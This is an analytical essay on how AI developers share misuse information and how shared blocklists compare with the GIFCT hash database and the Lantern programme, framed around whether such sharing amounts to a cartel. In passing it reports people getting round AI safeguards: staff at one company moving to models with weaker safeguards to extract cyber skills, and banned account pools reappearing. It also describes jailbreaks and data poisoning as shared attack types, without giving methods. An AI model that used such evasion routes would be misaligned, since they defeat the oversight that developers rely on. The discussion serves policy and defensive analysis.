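# Shared Blocklists and Threat-Sharing Among AI Developers: Safety Cooperation or Cartel?

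## What AI developers share about misuse, and what the cartel charge means

In threat-sharing, AI developers pass each other information about attackers, attack methods or dangerous capabilities. These developers build the large models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each monitors its own service and bans customers who break its rules. Six of them (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also share safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, under a voluntary agreement of March 2025.

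A shared blocklist goes further than information-sharing, because several firms use a common list of persons, accounts or items to refuse service or remove content. The public record shows that AI developers share information, but the claim that they also keep a common list of banned customers needs separate evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* covers weaknesses in models, threats (including "potential threat actors", the security trade's term for attackers) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but does not mention a list of customers to turn away.

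The distinction matters because of the cartel charge, which critics first made against social media companies. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Douek (2020) used the term for platforms that jointly remove content or people without adequate oversight. Whether it fits AI developers depends a good deal on what they share with each other.

### How a developer bans an account

Developers publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models, and they rely mostly on software to monitor for violations. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs classifiers alongside conversations, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained to spot particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can steer the model's answer, stop it from answering, warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the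 account. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI typically gives a warning or blocks the answer, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior".

The fullest description of how a user comes to be banned is in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and concerns violence. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged exchange, its context and any pattern over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, pass it up for closer review or find a bannable offence. If they find one, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, which can mean disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and watching for new ones.

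So a ban applies to the person as well as the account. To recognise somebody who comes back, a company has to keep identifying details, such as an email address, a payment card or a network address. It could share those same details with another company.

Links like these can lead a company to ban accounts that played no part in the conversation that prompted the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russia-based team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the team, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons development cases, the company banned every account it could link to the actor. That seems reasonable for people building autonomous weapons, but much less so if the link or the original suspicion is wrong.

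Developers can also ban users for many reasons besides dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* includes among its grounds opening an account from a country the company does not serve. Some rules reflect one firm's view of its own product. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic was to prohibit sustained and needless abuse of Claude from 12 November 2026. Another developer might think that rule silly, or might never have considered it.

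Banned users can appeal, but the appeal goes to the company that banned them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company "may" notify users of its reasons, and that a successful appeal reverses the penalty. Anthropic requires users to log in to the banned account to reach its appeal form. Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million bans and 42,000 successful appeals in the first half of 2026.

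### Why one company's ban is often not enough

A ban applies only at the company that issues it. Douek quotes the US congressman Ro Khanna making this complaint about social media, where someone could be "kicked off Facebook and just go open an account on Twitter". Someone banned by one AI developer can likewise try another the same day.

Anthropic has seen users shop around in this way. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They then moved to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. In a different case, the operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to chat with victims and other companies' models for the rest of the work. No developer could see the whole scheme from its own logs. Anthropic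 passed its findings to the other companies.

That second case is a very strong argument for sharing. OpenAI, too, says that it bans accounts and "where appropriate" shares insights with partners, in a company update quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

Sharing can only do so much, though, because no company can ban someone from a model that runs on their own machines. One China-based user whom Anthropic banned had been writing software to plan attacks on air defences, and was running a self-hosted model on an internal network as well as using Claude.

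### From a technique to a binding verdict

In a hypothetical case, a university virologist studies how a mosquito-borne virus changes as it passes from animal to animal. She asks Developer A's model which mutations would make the virus more harmful. A classifier flags her questions, a reviewer cannot tell whether they are for vaccine research or something worse, and Developer A closes her account. She has used her real name throughout and hidden nothing.

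The invented virologist's case is plausible. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Anthropic banned scientists this year without being able to tell whether their research was legitimate, because it reasoned that missing a real threat could be disastrous. One had wanted help with a grant application for experiments to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company calling the people involved "working scientists" and adding "We do not assert that they intended harm". But Anthropic had more evidence than awkward questions, because the scientists had got around its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, and the chikungunya experiments were meant for a military research institute. The virologist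 has done none of this, so her case is harder to judge.

She now applies to Developer B. What happens next depends on what A has told B, and the possibilities form a ladder from the least exclusionary to the most:

1. An attack technique. A tells B how somebody got past its safeguards, perhaps with a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that a model drops its usual refusals. The virologist used no such trick, so nothing B learns concerns her. B repairs its model and she signs up like anyone else.

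2. A hazardous prompt pattern. A describes the kind of question that worried it, and B teaches its own systems to refuse such questions. She gets an account at B but not the answers. Neither does any other virologist who asks the same thing, including people A never flagged. This sits low on the ladder because it singles nobody out, though it may well inconvenience more people than a ban would.

3. An indicator. This is a technical trace of misuse, such as an email address, a payment detail or a network address. B's systems recognise her card and set her account aside for a closer look. If the trace is her university's network address, her colleagues get the closer look as well. B still has to decide for itself whether anything she does on its service is wrong.

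4. A named actor. A tells B that this particular woman, at this particular institute, is a concern. B can now look for her under any email address and before she has typed a word. She can replace a payment card easily enough, but not her name.

5. A verdict. A tells B that it banned her for biological misuse. That is A's conclusion, as distinct from the evidence for it, and B may never learn that the reviewer was unsure. If all that travels is the word "banned", B cannot even tell a suspected weapons programme from a sign-up in the wrong country.

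6. A duty to act on the verdict. B has promised to refuse anyone A bans. B's own opinion of her no longer counts, and appealing to B is pointless because B decided nothing. She has to persuade A, and then hope that A's correction reaches every company that acted on the mistake.

If a company consults a list of verdicts on users and normally follows it, the list is already a shared blocklist, even if the company never promised to follow it. In practice, a verdict may work almost like a duty to block. A company that keeps a customer after a rival reports her as a suspected bioweapons developer gains one subscriber, and risks a catastrophe and a scandal if the rival is right. Most compliance departments would block her without a contract requiring it. This is a guess about incentives, and nobody has published figures that would test it.

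The documented sharing is mostly on the lower part of the ladder. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions in biology and cybersecurity that serve both honest and harmful purposes. The agreement also lets them share indicators and information about possible attackers. The permitted uses listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) include profiling threat actors and detecting misuse. None of these permissions obliges a member to refuse anyone service.

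Anthropic has gone somewhat further. When it found weapons developers working across several platforms, it shared its findings with "industry counterparts" so that they could disrupt the activity too, by which it meant banning those actors. Each counterpart still decides for itself, with no duty to act. It can decide better if it gets the evidence rather than only a name and a conclusion. It can also check what it hears against its own records, as Anthropic says it does with outside threat data.

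OpenAI says it uses blocklists, among other automated tools, to find forbidden content on its own services, but that is not evidence of whether several companies refuse the same customers.

### Cartels and boycotts

An ordinary cartel is a group of competitors who agree to stop competing on something that matters to their customers. They fix prices, limit output or divide the market, and they generally try to keep the agreement secret. A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with a particular party. Suppose a town's wholesalers agree not to supply a shop that sells too cheaply. Any one of them could usually drop the shop on its own, and the owner would go to another, but when they all refuse, the owner has no other wholesaler in town to buy from.

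The virologist is complaining about a boycott. A is choosing its customers when it bans her on its own, but if A, B and the other leading developers agree to ban her, she is in the same position as the shopkeeper.

The developers can fairly reply that they have announced their arrangement, that it fixes no price, and that its stated purpose is to prevent serious harm. Douek made a similar observation about the social media arrangements, which the companies advertised and much of the public wanted. These are real differences from a price-fixing ring, but they help the virologist less than one might think. Although the Forum has announced what kinds of information its members share, she can't learn from that whether her name is included. The absence of price-fixing doesn't help her if no one will sell to her. And the safety purpose is easier to accept for bioweapons than when the suspects are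 business rivals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies also use the Forum to detect competitors who copy their models.

It seems better, then, to set the label aside and ask whether each arrangement stops real misuse that developers acting separately would miss, and whether it shuts people out with no alternative and no remedy.

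The dating-app case does well on the first question because the scheme was spread over several companies and each held only a piece. The virologist's case does badly because, if B's own classifiers would have flagged her questions anyway, A's warning adds only a prejudice against her. On the second question, an alternative must be a model good enough for her work, from a company that has not agreed to refuse her. A remedy must ensure that someone will review the evidence and can reverse the exclusion everywhere it took effect. Sharing an attack technique raises no difficulty here, since it excludes nobody. If all the leading developers were bound by one verdict, she would have no alternative, and no remedy unless somebody deliberately built one.

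An arrangement can pass the first test and fail the second, and there is reason to expect this where companies share identities, because the worst offenders are good at operating without a fixed one. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The virologist has one name, one bank card and a university email address, so a system that matches names and cards will find her every time. To catch operations like the one it attributed to Alibaba, Anthropic looks for irregular activity across many accounts and tries to trace it to the organisation behind them. Information about how such an operation behaves would probably help another developer more than a list of its discarded email addresses, and would put far fewer honest customers at risk.

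## Deciding what may be shared: the Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum's agreement governs what information members may share with each other and how recipients may use it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and all six companies signed the agreement in March 2025.

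In the meantime, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its reports on misuse, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. That can't have raised many legal problems, since the findings were being published anyway. Sharing private material is harder because competitors who do so may break competition law. The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out what the firms could share and what legal protections they needed.

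Sharing is voluntary. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that every member is party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". The term "side agreement" suggests a document separate from membership, which would make it easier to bring in outsiders.

The Forum wants to extend sharing beyond the six members, which it describes as a first step. In its progress update of February 2026, it announced a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models. In its issue brief of 12 May, it added that it was exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Each new signatory leaves one fewer alternative for attackers, and for customers whom a member has flagged by mistake.

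### Three kinds of information

Anything that members share under the agreement must fall into one of three categories: vulnerabilities, capabilities of concern, or threats.

Vulnerabilities are flaws in the models. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from). All of these are attack techniques, the lowest rung of the ladder. Sharing them can still lead to bans, because once Developer B knows the wording of a jailbreak, it can search its own logs and ban whoever used it. But B is then acting on what happened on its own service, and it can read the whole conversation before it decides.

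Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm. The Forum mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. A warning about such a capability doesn't identify any user. But if Developer A tells the others that its newest model can talk a novice through a difficult step in growing a virus, they will probably test their own models for the same ability, and may well train them to refuse questions about that step. The warning has then become a hazardous prompt pattern, and the virologist from the earlier example can no longer get answers to her questions, even though she keeps her account.

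Only the threats category covers people. It includes attack vectors, which are routes into a system and so a kind of technique, and cyber-threat indicators, which are indicators in the ladder's sense. It also includes "potential threat actors", which belong on the fourth rung, the named actor. This item is the closest to a blocklist, because a company that receives a name can add it directly to one. The Forum has not published how strong a suspicion must be before a member may share a name, so "potential" could cover a criminal gang with a long record or one person who asked an odd question.

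The Frontier Model Forum defines the category as threats "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models", which is some comfort for the virologist. That describes people who attack a model by breaking into it or tricking it, and she did neither. On a literal reading, A has no category for her name. The operators of the fake dating apps might also fall outside the definition, insofar as they used the model much as any customer would. Romance fraud also fits poorly with the agreement's stated purpose of managing key risks to national security and public safety.

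But "unauthorized" can be read broadly. A customer who breaks the terms of service is arguably using the model without authorisation, and a banned customer who opens a second account certainly is. The scientists whom Anthropic banned this year had got around its regional restrictions. So A could argue that the virologist became a threat when she tried to return. The agreement may well define the term more narrowly, but only the signatories know whether it does.

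Two days after publishing the brief, the Frontier Model Forum presented slides at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. One slide gave attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators as examples of threats but left out potential threat actors. The omission probably isn't significant, because the same slide also dropped adversarial inputs from the examples of vulnerabilities, so somebody was most likely shortening the text to fit.

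### What a member may do with what it learns

The Forum's May brief also lists nine ways a recipient may use shared information. It does not discuss how these uses would affect individual customers, so the last column here is inference.

| Permitted use | What the Forum includes in it | Likely effect on an individual customer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection systems; threat intelligence, including indicators of compromise and "threat actor profiling" | Direct |
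| Monitoring and detection systems | Systems that spot anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse | Direct |
| Incident response | Working out procedures and countermeasures in advance | Possible, if a ban is one of the countermeasures |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures | Possible, if a policy covers who may open an account |
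| Safeguards | Defences against known attack methods | Falls mainly on people who use those methods |
| Safe development of models | Training that closes known safety gaps | Changes what the model will answer, for everyone |
| Model evaluations | Automated tests, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses | None directly |
| Safety research | Research on safety, including independent evaluations | None directly |
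| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in the company's own systems | None directly |

Refusing service to a customer because another member flagged her is not on the list. Does that mean the agreement forbids it?

One could argue that the agreement bars a company from using shared information to turn a particular person away. Recipients may apply the information "only within defined categories", and every category is about improving a system, a plan, a policy or a piece of research. A company's security team would find this reading absurd, because the agreement would let them profile a threat actor and build systems to detect misuse, but then require them to keep serving the person they had detected.

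The most sensible reading seems to lie between the two. B may use A's tip to decide whose account to examine, and it may ban the virologist for what it finds there. If it finds nothing, none of the nine uses clearly allows B to refuse her service. But this interpretation relies on a summary table, and a member's lawyer could reasonably argue for a broader reading, so the published evidence leaves the question open.

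A company could also cross this line without anyone deciding to. Suppose B loads the indicators it receives into the software that screens new accounts. This looks like a permitted use because it improves a system for detecting potential misuse. But if the software rejects every sign-up that matches, B has refused the virologist purely on A's word, without any employee looking at her case. If it sends matches to a human reviewer instead, B has only taken a closer look. A single software setting determines which happens, so an auditor would learn more from that setting than from the list of permitted uses.

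The Forum also requires most of these uses to serve only safety and security purposes. This should stop B from using A's warnings to gain a commercial advantage, although it leaves some room for argument when the suspect is a rival company copying a member's models. The requirement does little for the virologist, because keeping a suspected bioweapons developer off a model is clearly a safety purpose.

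### What members have exchanged, and what outsiders can check

In its February update, the Forum reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information", which on its face includes all three categories. But its only examples were vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", none of which identifies a person. The update therefore doesn't show whether members have shared the names of suspected attackers or, so far, only techniques.

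The guidance on dual-use prompts deserves more attention than it seems to get, because it covers how a model should respond to them. If all six companies adopt the same practice, their models will tend to refuse the same questions, and a researcher refused by one will be refused by the rest. Whether this happens depends on how closely the members follow the guidance. An individual appeal would not help her, since nobody has flagged her.

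The Forum also reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This may well be true, but the Forum gives no example that an outsider could test.

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* does not list the text of the agreement. Neither the February update nor the May brief gives the number of items shared, how many concerned identifiable people, or how often a tip turned out to be wrong. They also don't specify whether the sender of a mistaken tip must correct it, and they describe no way for a person to learn that a member has flagged her or to appeal.

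Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, because publishing the names of suspected attackers would alert the real ones and could ruin anyone wrongly suspected. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how many names the members exchanged last year, or from reading the clause on permitted uses.

The Forum defends confidentiality by arguing that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". That is probably true, but all three are dangers to the companies. The brief does not discuss the people whose details the companies might pass on, and one piece of its advice could make matters worse for them. The Forum observes that not every "anomaly, near-miss, false positive or concerning signal" deserves a formal report to the authorities, and that voluntary sharing is generally the better channel for these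 lesser events. This is good advice for flaws in a model, since engineers can learn a lot from a near miss, but when the concern is a suspicion about a person, it means that companies share the weakest evidence through the channel with the fewest formalities.

Elsewhere, however, the Forum warns against over-sharing, which it describes as burdening recipients with information that lacks context or clear relevance. Meserole likewise told Congress that channels should favour meaningful signals over volume. A name marked only "banned" would not meet that standard. A member following this advice would send fewer names and include the evidence.

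The Forum doesn't mention a common list of banned users, but that is evidence only about this agreement. Companies could keep such a list under another arrangement, or create the equivalent without planning to. If each of the six saves every name the others send, they will soon have six private lists of mostly the same people. An outsider would find no shared blocklist, but the effect on the virologist would be nearly the same.

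### Tips between companies, and the government's channels

Developers also warn each other outside any published framework. Anthropic's warnings about the dating-app network and the weapons developers concerned particular actors, which puts them higher on the ladder than anything the Forum has documented in detail. The Forum's list of permitted uses may not bind companies that deal with each other directly. Members could therefore avoid strict regulation of the Forum's channel by contacting each other directly.

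The US government has also sought its own channel for sharing information. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Companies in individual sectors already use such centres to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks, but this would be the first to serve a technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that a draft memo on how to set it up was still circulating among agencies, with no completion date. Nick Andersen, an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said the government wanted to get the centre right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later, although the Forum's members had already signed their agreement almost a year earlier.

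There is a respectable case against building the centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, the IT-ISAC, argues for using what exists, and Meserole gave Congress similar advice. Both run existing channels, so their view is unsurprising, but they may be right that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, sees more promise in the AI-ISAC. She worries that AI companies will form private consortia that exclude outsiders, and a centre under the Department of Homeland Security would at least have a supervisor. It is unclear how much a supervisor would help a banned customer. The Action Plan's stated purpose for the centre is to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, and a supervisor with that job might never check whether a particular name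 belonged in a warning.

Since then the administration has launched a similarly structured body for a different subject, software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) announced this clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, in July. Rozen reports in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* that it brings together AI developers, including makers of open-source models, and providers of essential services. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the clearinghouse takes in reports of flaws that AI systems have discovered, checks them, removes duplicates and speeds the fixes to whoever needs them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes in *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* that the plan for it mirrors the recommendation for an AI-ISAC. But reporting a flaw in a hospital's software doesn't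 exclude anyone from a service, so GOLD EAGLE has no bearing on the cartel charge unless it starts to handle information about users.

The AI-ISAC's prospects look uncertain. In early October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others, but it did not include CISA, whose official had been describing progress on the centre (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

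The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia, plans another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, for intelligence on threats involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). With several channels in operation, a mistaken warning could be shared through one and its correction through another, or the correction might not be shared at all.

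### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against the sexual abuse of children online, runs a programme called Lantern that goes further than anything the Forum has publicly documented. According to the *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, a participating company that detects abuse acts on its own platform and can then send the others a signal, which may be an account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. The consultancy BSR, which assessed the programme's effects on human rights, found that signals could include personal details such as a name, a date of birth or contact information. Companies can therefore use Lantern to share information about named actors. Because the company has already acted against the account, a signal also conveys, to some extent, the company's judgment that the account was abusive.

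BSR counted ten participants at the time of its assessment and described the eligible companies as social media platforms, messaging apps, file-sharing services and similar businesses. The Tech Coalition now accepts applications from "qualifying tech companies and financial institutions", which could presumably include an AI developer. It does not accept governments, police forces, charities or researchers. Five companies joined in 2025, three of them financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review*. There is good reason to include financial institutions, since some abusers extort money from their victims and need a way to collect it. But including them also means that a mistaken signal from a messaging app could now lead a bank to question a customer.

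A company that receives a signal through Lantern should review it manually and establish that the user has broken the company's own policies before acting on it. The Forum's published terms have no such rule, so its nine uses leave open what a recipient should do before acting. The rule keeps Lantern off the top rung, because one company's conclusion does not bind the rest.

The Tech Coalition also reports that between 2023 and 2025 participants shared 2,047,982 signals and took 353,806 enforcement actions, of which 164,575 were against accounts and most of the others against web addresses. That is about one action for every six signals. The ratio doesn't measure errors, because several signals may concern one account and many of the people flagged will never have used the recipient's service. It is consistent with companies checking signals before they act, but BSR's account describes what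 participants should do, not necessarily what they do, and two million signals is a lot to review by hand. Lantern publishes counts and a human rights assessment even though it handles more sensitive information than the Forum is known to handle, so the Forum could surely publish counts too.

Lantern's rule suits child abuse material unusually well, because the material is illegal almost everywhere and a reviewer who opens the flagged account can often see it. An AI developer may have no such evidence. The virologist applying to Developer B is a new customer with an empty account, so B cannot establish that she has broken its policies. Under Lantern's rule, B would have to let her in and watch what she does. B can easily accept that with a fraudster or a spammer. With a suspected bioweapons developer, B may fear that answering even one question is too great a risk, and it will be tempted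 to take A's word that she is dangerous.

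## Running a shared database: the terrorist-content precedent

Online platforms have most of a decade of experience with relying on each other's judgments about what is abusive. Four large platforms set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members use a shared database to warn each other about terrorist videos, images and documents. The database is a shared blocklist, though it lists files rather than people. For each file it stores a hash, a short digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise a copy without receiving the file.

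Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), which counts five members offering AI among their services. The database has no field for customer names, so joining doesn't mean that Anthropic tells the other members anything about its customers.

### How a file gets onto the list

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a recording of a terrorist attack, posted by an admirer of the attackers. She decides that it breaks the site's rules and fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the published criteria for what may go into the database. The site's software calculates a hash from the file. She adds labels for the kind of content, the group behind it if she knows, and what the content does, such as glorifying an attack or recruiting. The site uploads the hash and labels, but not the video or the poster's name.

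The other members regularly check files on their own services against the stored hashes. When a file matches, each member decides what to do under its own rules. One site might delete the copy at once, while another leaves it up because it is part of a documentary. In its report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) stresses that adding a hash does not automatically trigger action on anyone else's platform.

On the ladder from technique to binding verdict, a labelled hash is a verdict about an item, but members have no duty to act on it. They can still set their software to delete every match without human review, and GIFCT's report for 2024 gives no figure for how many do.

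Members can also record whether they agree with a file's label and with its inclusion. If most members did this, they would be checking each other's decisions. By the end of 2024, only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Nearly all of it was in agreement, which is mildly reassuring, but members choose which hashes to comment on and may agree less about the rest.

### Exact and approximate matches

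According to GIFCT, the database supports two types of hash. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, identifies exact copies, so two files with matching hashes are almost certainly the same. A perceptual hash, such as PDQ for images, is similar for pictures that look similar, so it can recognise a photograph that someone has resized.

Someone has to set the match threshold, which is how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. PDQ turns a picture into a string of 256 ones and zeros. A simplified version with only 16 shows how the comparison works.

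| | Hash | Positions that differ from the stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| Stored image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Upload A, the same picture at another size | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 2 |
| Upload B, a different picture with a similar layout | 0011 1010 0100 0111 | 5 |

A member that counts three or fewer differences as a match flags only Upload A. A member that allows up to five also flags Upload B, an innocent photograph, as terrorist content.

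The risk of an accidental match grows quickly as the threshold loosens. If an unrelated picture's hash were a random string of 16 bits, it would differ from the stored hash in at most three positions about 1% of the time (697 of the 65,536 possible strings) and in at most five about 10.5% of the time. Accidental matches are far rarer with 256 positions, because two random strings would usually differ in close to 128 of them. The threshold still matters, though, because the hashes of real pictures aren't random and a database with millions of hashes gives every upload millions of chances to match something by accident.

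With a sensible threshold, though, most wrongful removals will probably have other causes. A moderator may have mislabelled the original file, or the match may be correct but the person may have a good reason for posting the file. A television report on a massacre can contain the same footage as the killers' propaganda, and hash matching can't distinguish the two.

### From child-abuse images to terrorist videos

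The method comes from the effort to remove images of child sexual abuse. Douek traces it to PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that the researcher Hany Farid and Microsoft developed in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Companies check uploads against databases run by non-profits, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain.

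The subject suited the method because almost everyone agrees on what the material is and that nobody should post it. The IWF's staff also check what they list by eye. IWF's *All-time hash data* reports that they assessed 514,831 images and videos of abuse this way in 2025, and that a separate team reviews their assessments. GIFCT receives only hashes, not the videos, so it has to rely on its members to check their own entries and each other's.

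In 2016 the social media companies were reluctant to extend the method to terrorism. People disagree much more about what counts as terrorist speech, and some governments use the word for their opponents. Douek quotes a technology executive who predicted that once governments heard of a central database, "they would all come knocking." But after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to pass a law unless the companies took "voluntary" measures. By the end of the year the companies had announced the database. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT the following year.

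In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and copies of the video spread widely. Governments demanded that the companies do more, and the companies expanded GIFCT and turned it from a joint project into a separate non-profit with its own staff. GIFCT also created what it now calls the Incident Response Framework, a procedure for alerting members when an attack is likely to produce footage that spreads online.

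The criteria for inclusion widened as well. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers film of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in formats such as PDF. It now applies its own criteria rather than any single government's list. There was good reason for the change, since a list of Islamist groups would never have covered the Christchurch gunman, a white supremacist. But outsiders, who can check whether a group is on the UN list, can't see how members judge whether a video glorifies terrorism.

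Governments have no access to the database, according to GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022). This answers only part of the executive's worry, because a government can still press one member to treat a video as terrorist content. If that member gives in, the video's hash goes out to all the others.

### What the database holds and who runs it

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, including some 123,500 that members had added that year. At the end of 2024, about 2.3 million hashes represented only roughly 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. Each item had between five and six hashes on average, partly because people keep posting new versions of the same material. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) had counted about 90,000 videos, so the number of videos has fallen, probably because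 members have been reviewing old entries and removing some.

At the end of 2024, about 91% of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour. Of these, 76% were labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, 17% as graphic violence, 5% as recruitment and instruction, and 2% as imminent and credible threats. The categories that are easiest to defend are the smallest. About 1.6 million hashes are there because a member judged that a file glorifies terrorism, and that judgment often depends on who posted the file and why.

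Members may remove a hash if, for example, a colleague reviews it again or another member objects. They may also remove one because they have deleted the underlying file, as privacy law can require, though GIFCT says removing the hash is optional in that case. If a member deletes the file but leaves the hash, nobody can check whether the file was classified correctly until another copy turns up.

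GIFCT activated its incident framework 21 times between 2019 and the end of 2024, seven of them in 2024. Eleven of the 21 were alerts only, and the other ten also allowed members to add hashes of the attackers' footage. In 2025, GIFCT activated the framework 14 times across seven countries. It also revised the framework that year, so the new rules may explain part of the increase.

GIFCT's membership grew from 27 companies at the end of 2023 (GIFCT, 2024) to 33 a year later and 39 at the end of 2025. Seven joined in 2025, including Anthropic, TikTok, Snap and Roblox. X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left to concentrate on its internal safety work. Not every member uses the database. At the end of 2024, about two dozen services were connected to it or were connecting.

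*Inside the Decline of GIFCT*, from the newsletter The Final Boss, claims that GIFCT had earlier turned TikTok down and so denied it access to the database. The source is weak, but if the claim is right, a board of TikTok's competitors had kept it from using a safety tool.

That board is now slightly broader. GIFCT's *Governance* lists Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as members by virtue of being founders, along with up to two members elected each year. Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats for 2026, and Meta chairs the board. An early assessment of GIFCT's effects on human rights had recommended opening the board to companies other than the founders. The founders still have a majority, and the committee of outside experts and government representatives can only advise. Twitch belongs to Amazon and YouTube to Google, so four of the five seats belong to companies that also share information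 about AI threats through the Frontier Model Forum.

### An album cover, a war and a lawsuit

In December 2008 the IWF listed an image of a naked girl, the cover of the 1976 album *Virgin Killer* by the German rock band Scorpions. British internet providers then blocked Wikipedia's article about the album, and most people in Britain couldn't edit Wikipedia at all.

The list involved contained web addresses rather than image hashes, though Douek describes the incident as a mistaken addition to the IWF's image database. To enforce the list, the providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared machines. This made a large part of Britain look like the same few visitors, so Wikipedia's defences against vandals blocked them all together. The IWF withdrew the listing within days, citing the picture's age and wide availability, though it still considered the image potentially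 illegal.

Even if the IWF was right about the picture, most of the people affected had never looked at it. The damage came from how the providers acted on the list, which the IWF didn't control. AI developers who share network addresses could easily cause similar damage. If Developer A reports the virologist's university address and Developer B blocks it, everyone at the university loses access to B's services.

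The Syrian case is more serious. In 2017 YouTube introduced new software to find extremist videos and removed thousands of recordings that activists and monitoring groups had posted to document the war in Syria. Some were potential evidence of war crimes. YouTube restored many of the recordings after the groups protested.

One platform made these errors with its own software, so it would be wrong to count them against the shared database. They are still relevant because they show how easily a competent company can mistake evidence of an atrocity for a celebration of one. If a moderator makes that mistake and adds the file's hash to the database, every other member receives the hash with the wrong label. The person who filmed the attack may then see the video removed from one site after another, and no one at the later sites will know why the first one flagged it. Outsiders cannot tell whether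 this has happened to any Syrian footage, because only members can search the database.

The third case is an allegation of deliberate abuse. In February 2022 three adult performers sued Meta and the company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who worked with rival sites on Meta's internal list of dangerous organisations and individuals. They claimed that Meta had then hashed the performers' content as terrorist material and shared the hashes with other platforms through GIFCT's database. Both companies denied the allegations, and Engadget quoted GIFCT as saying that it knew of no evidence for the theory.

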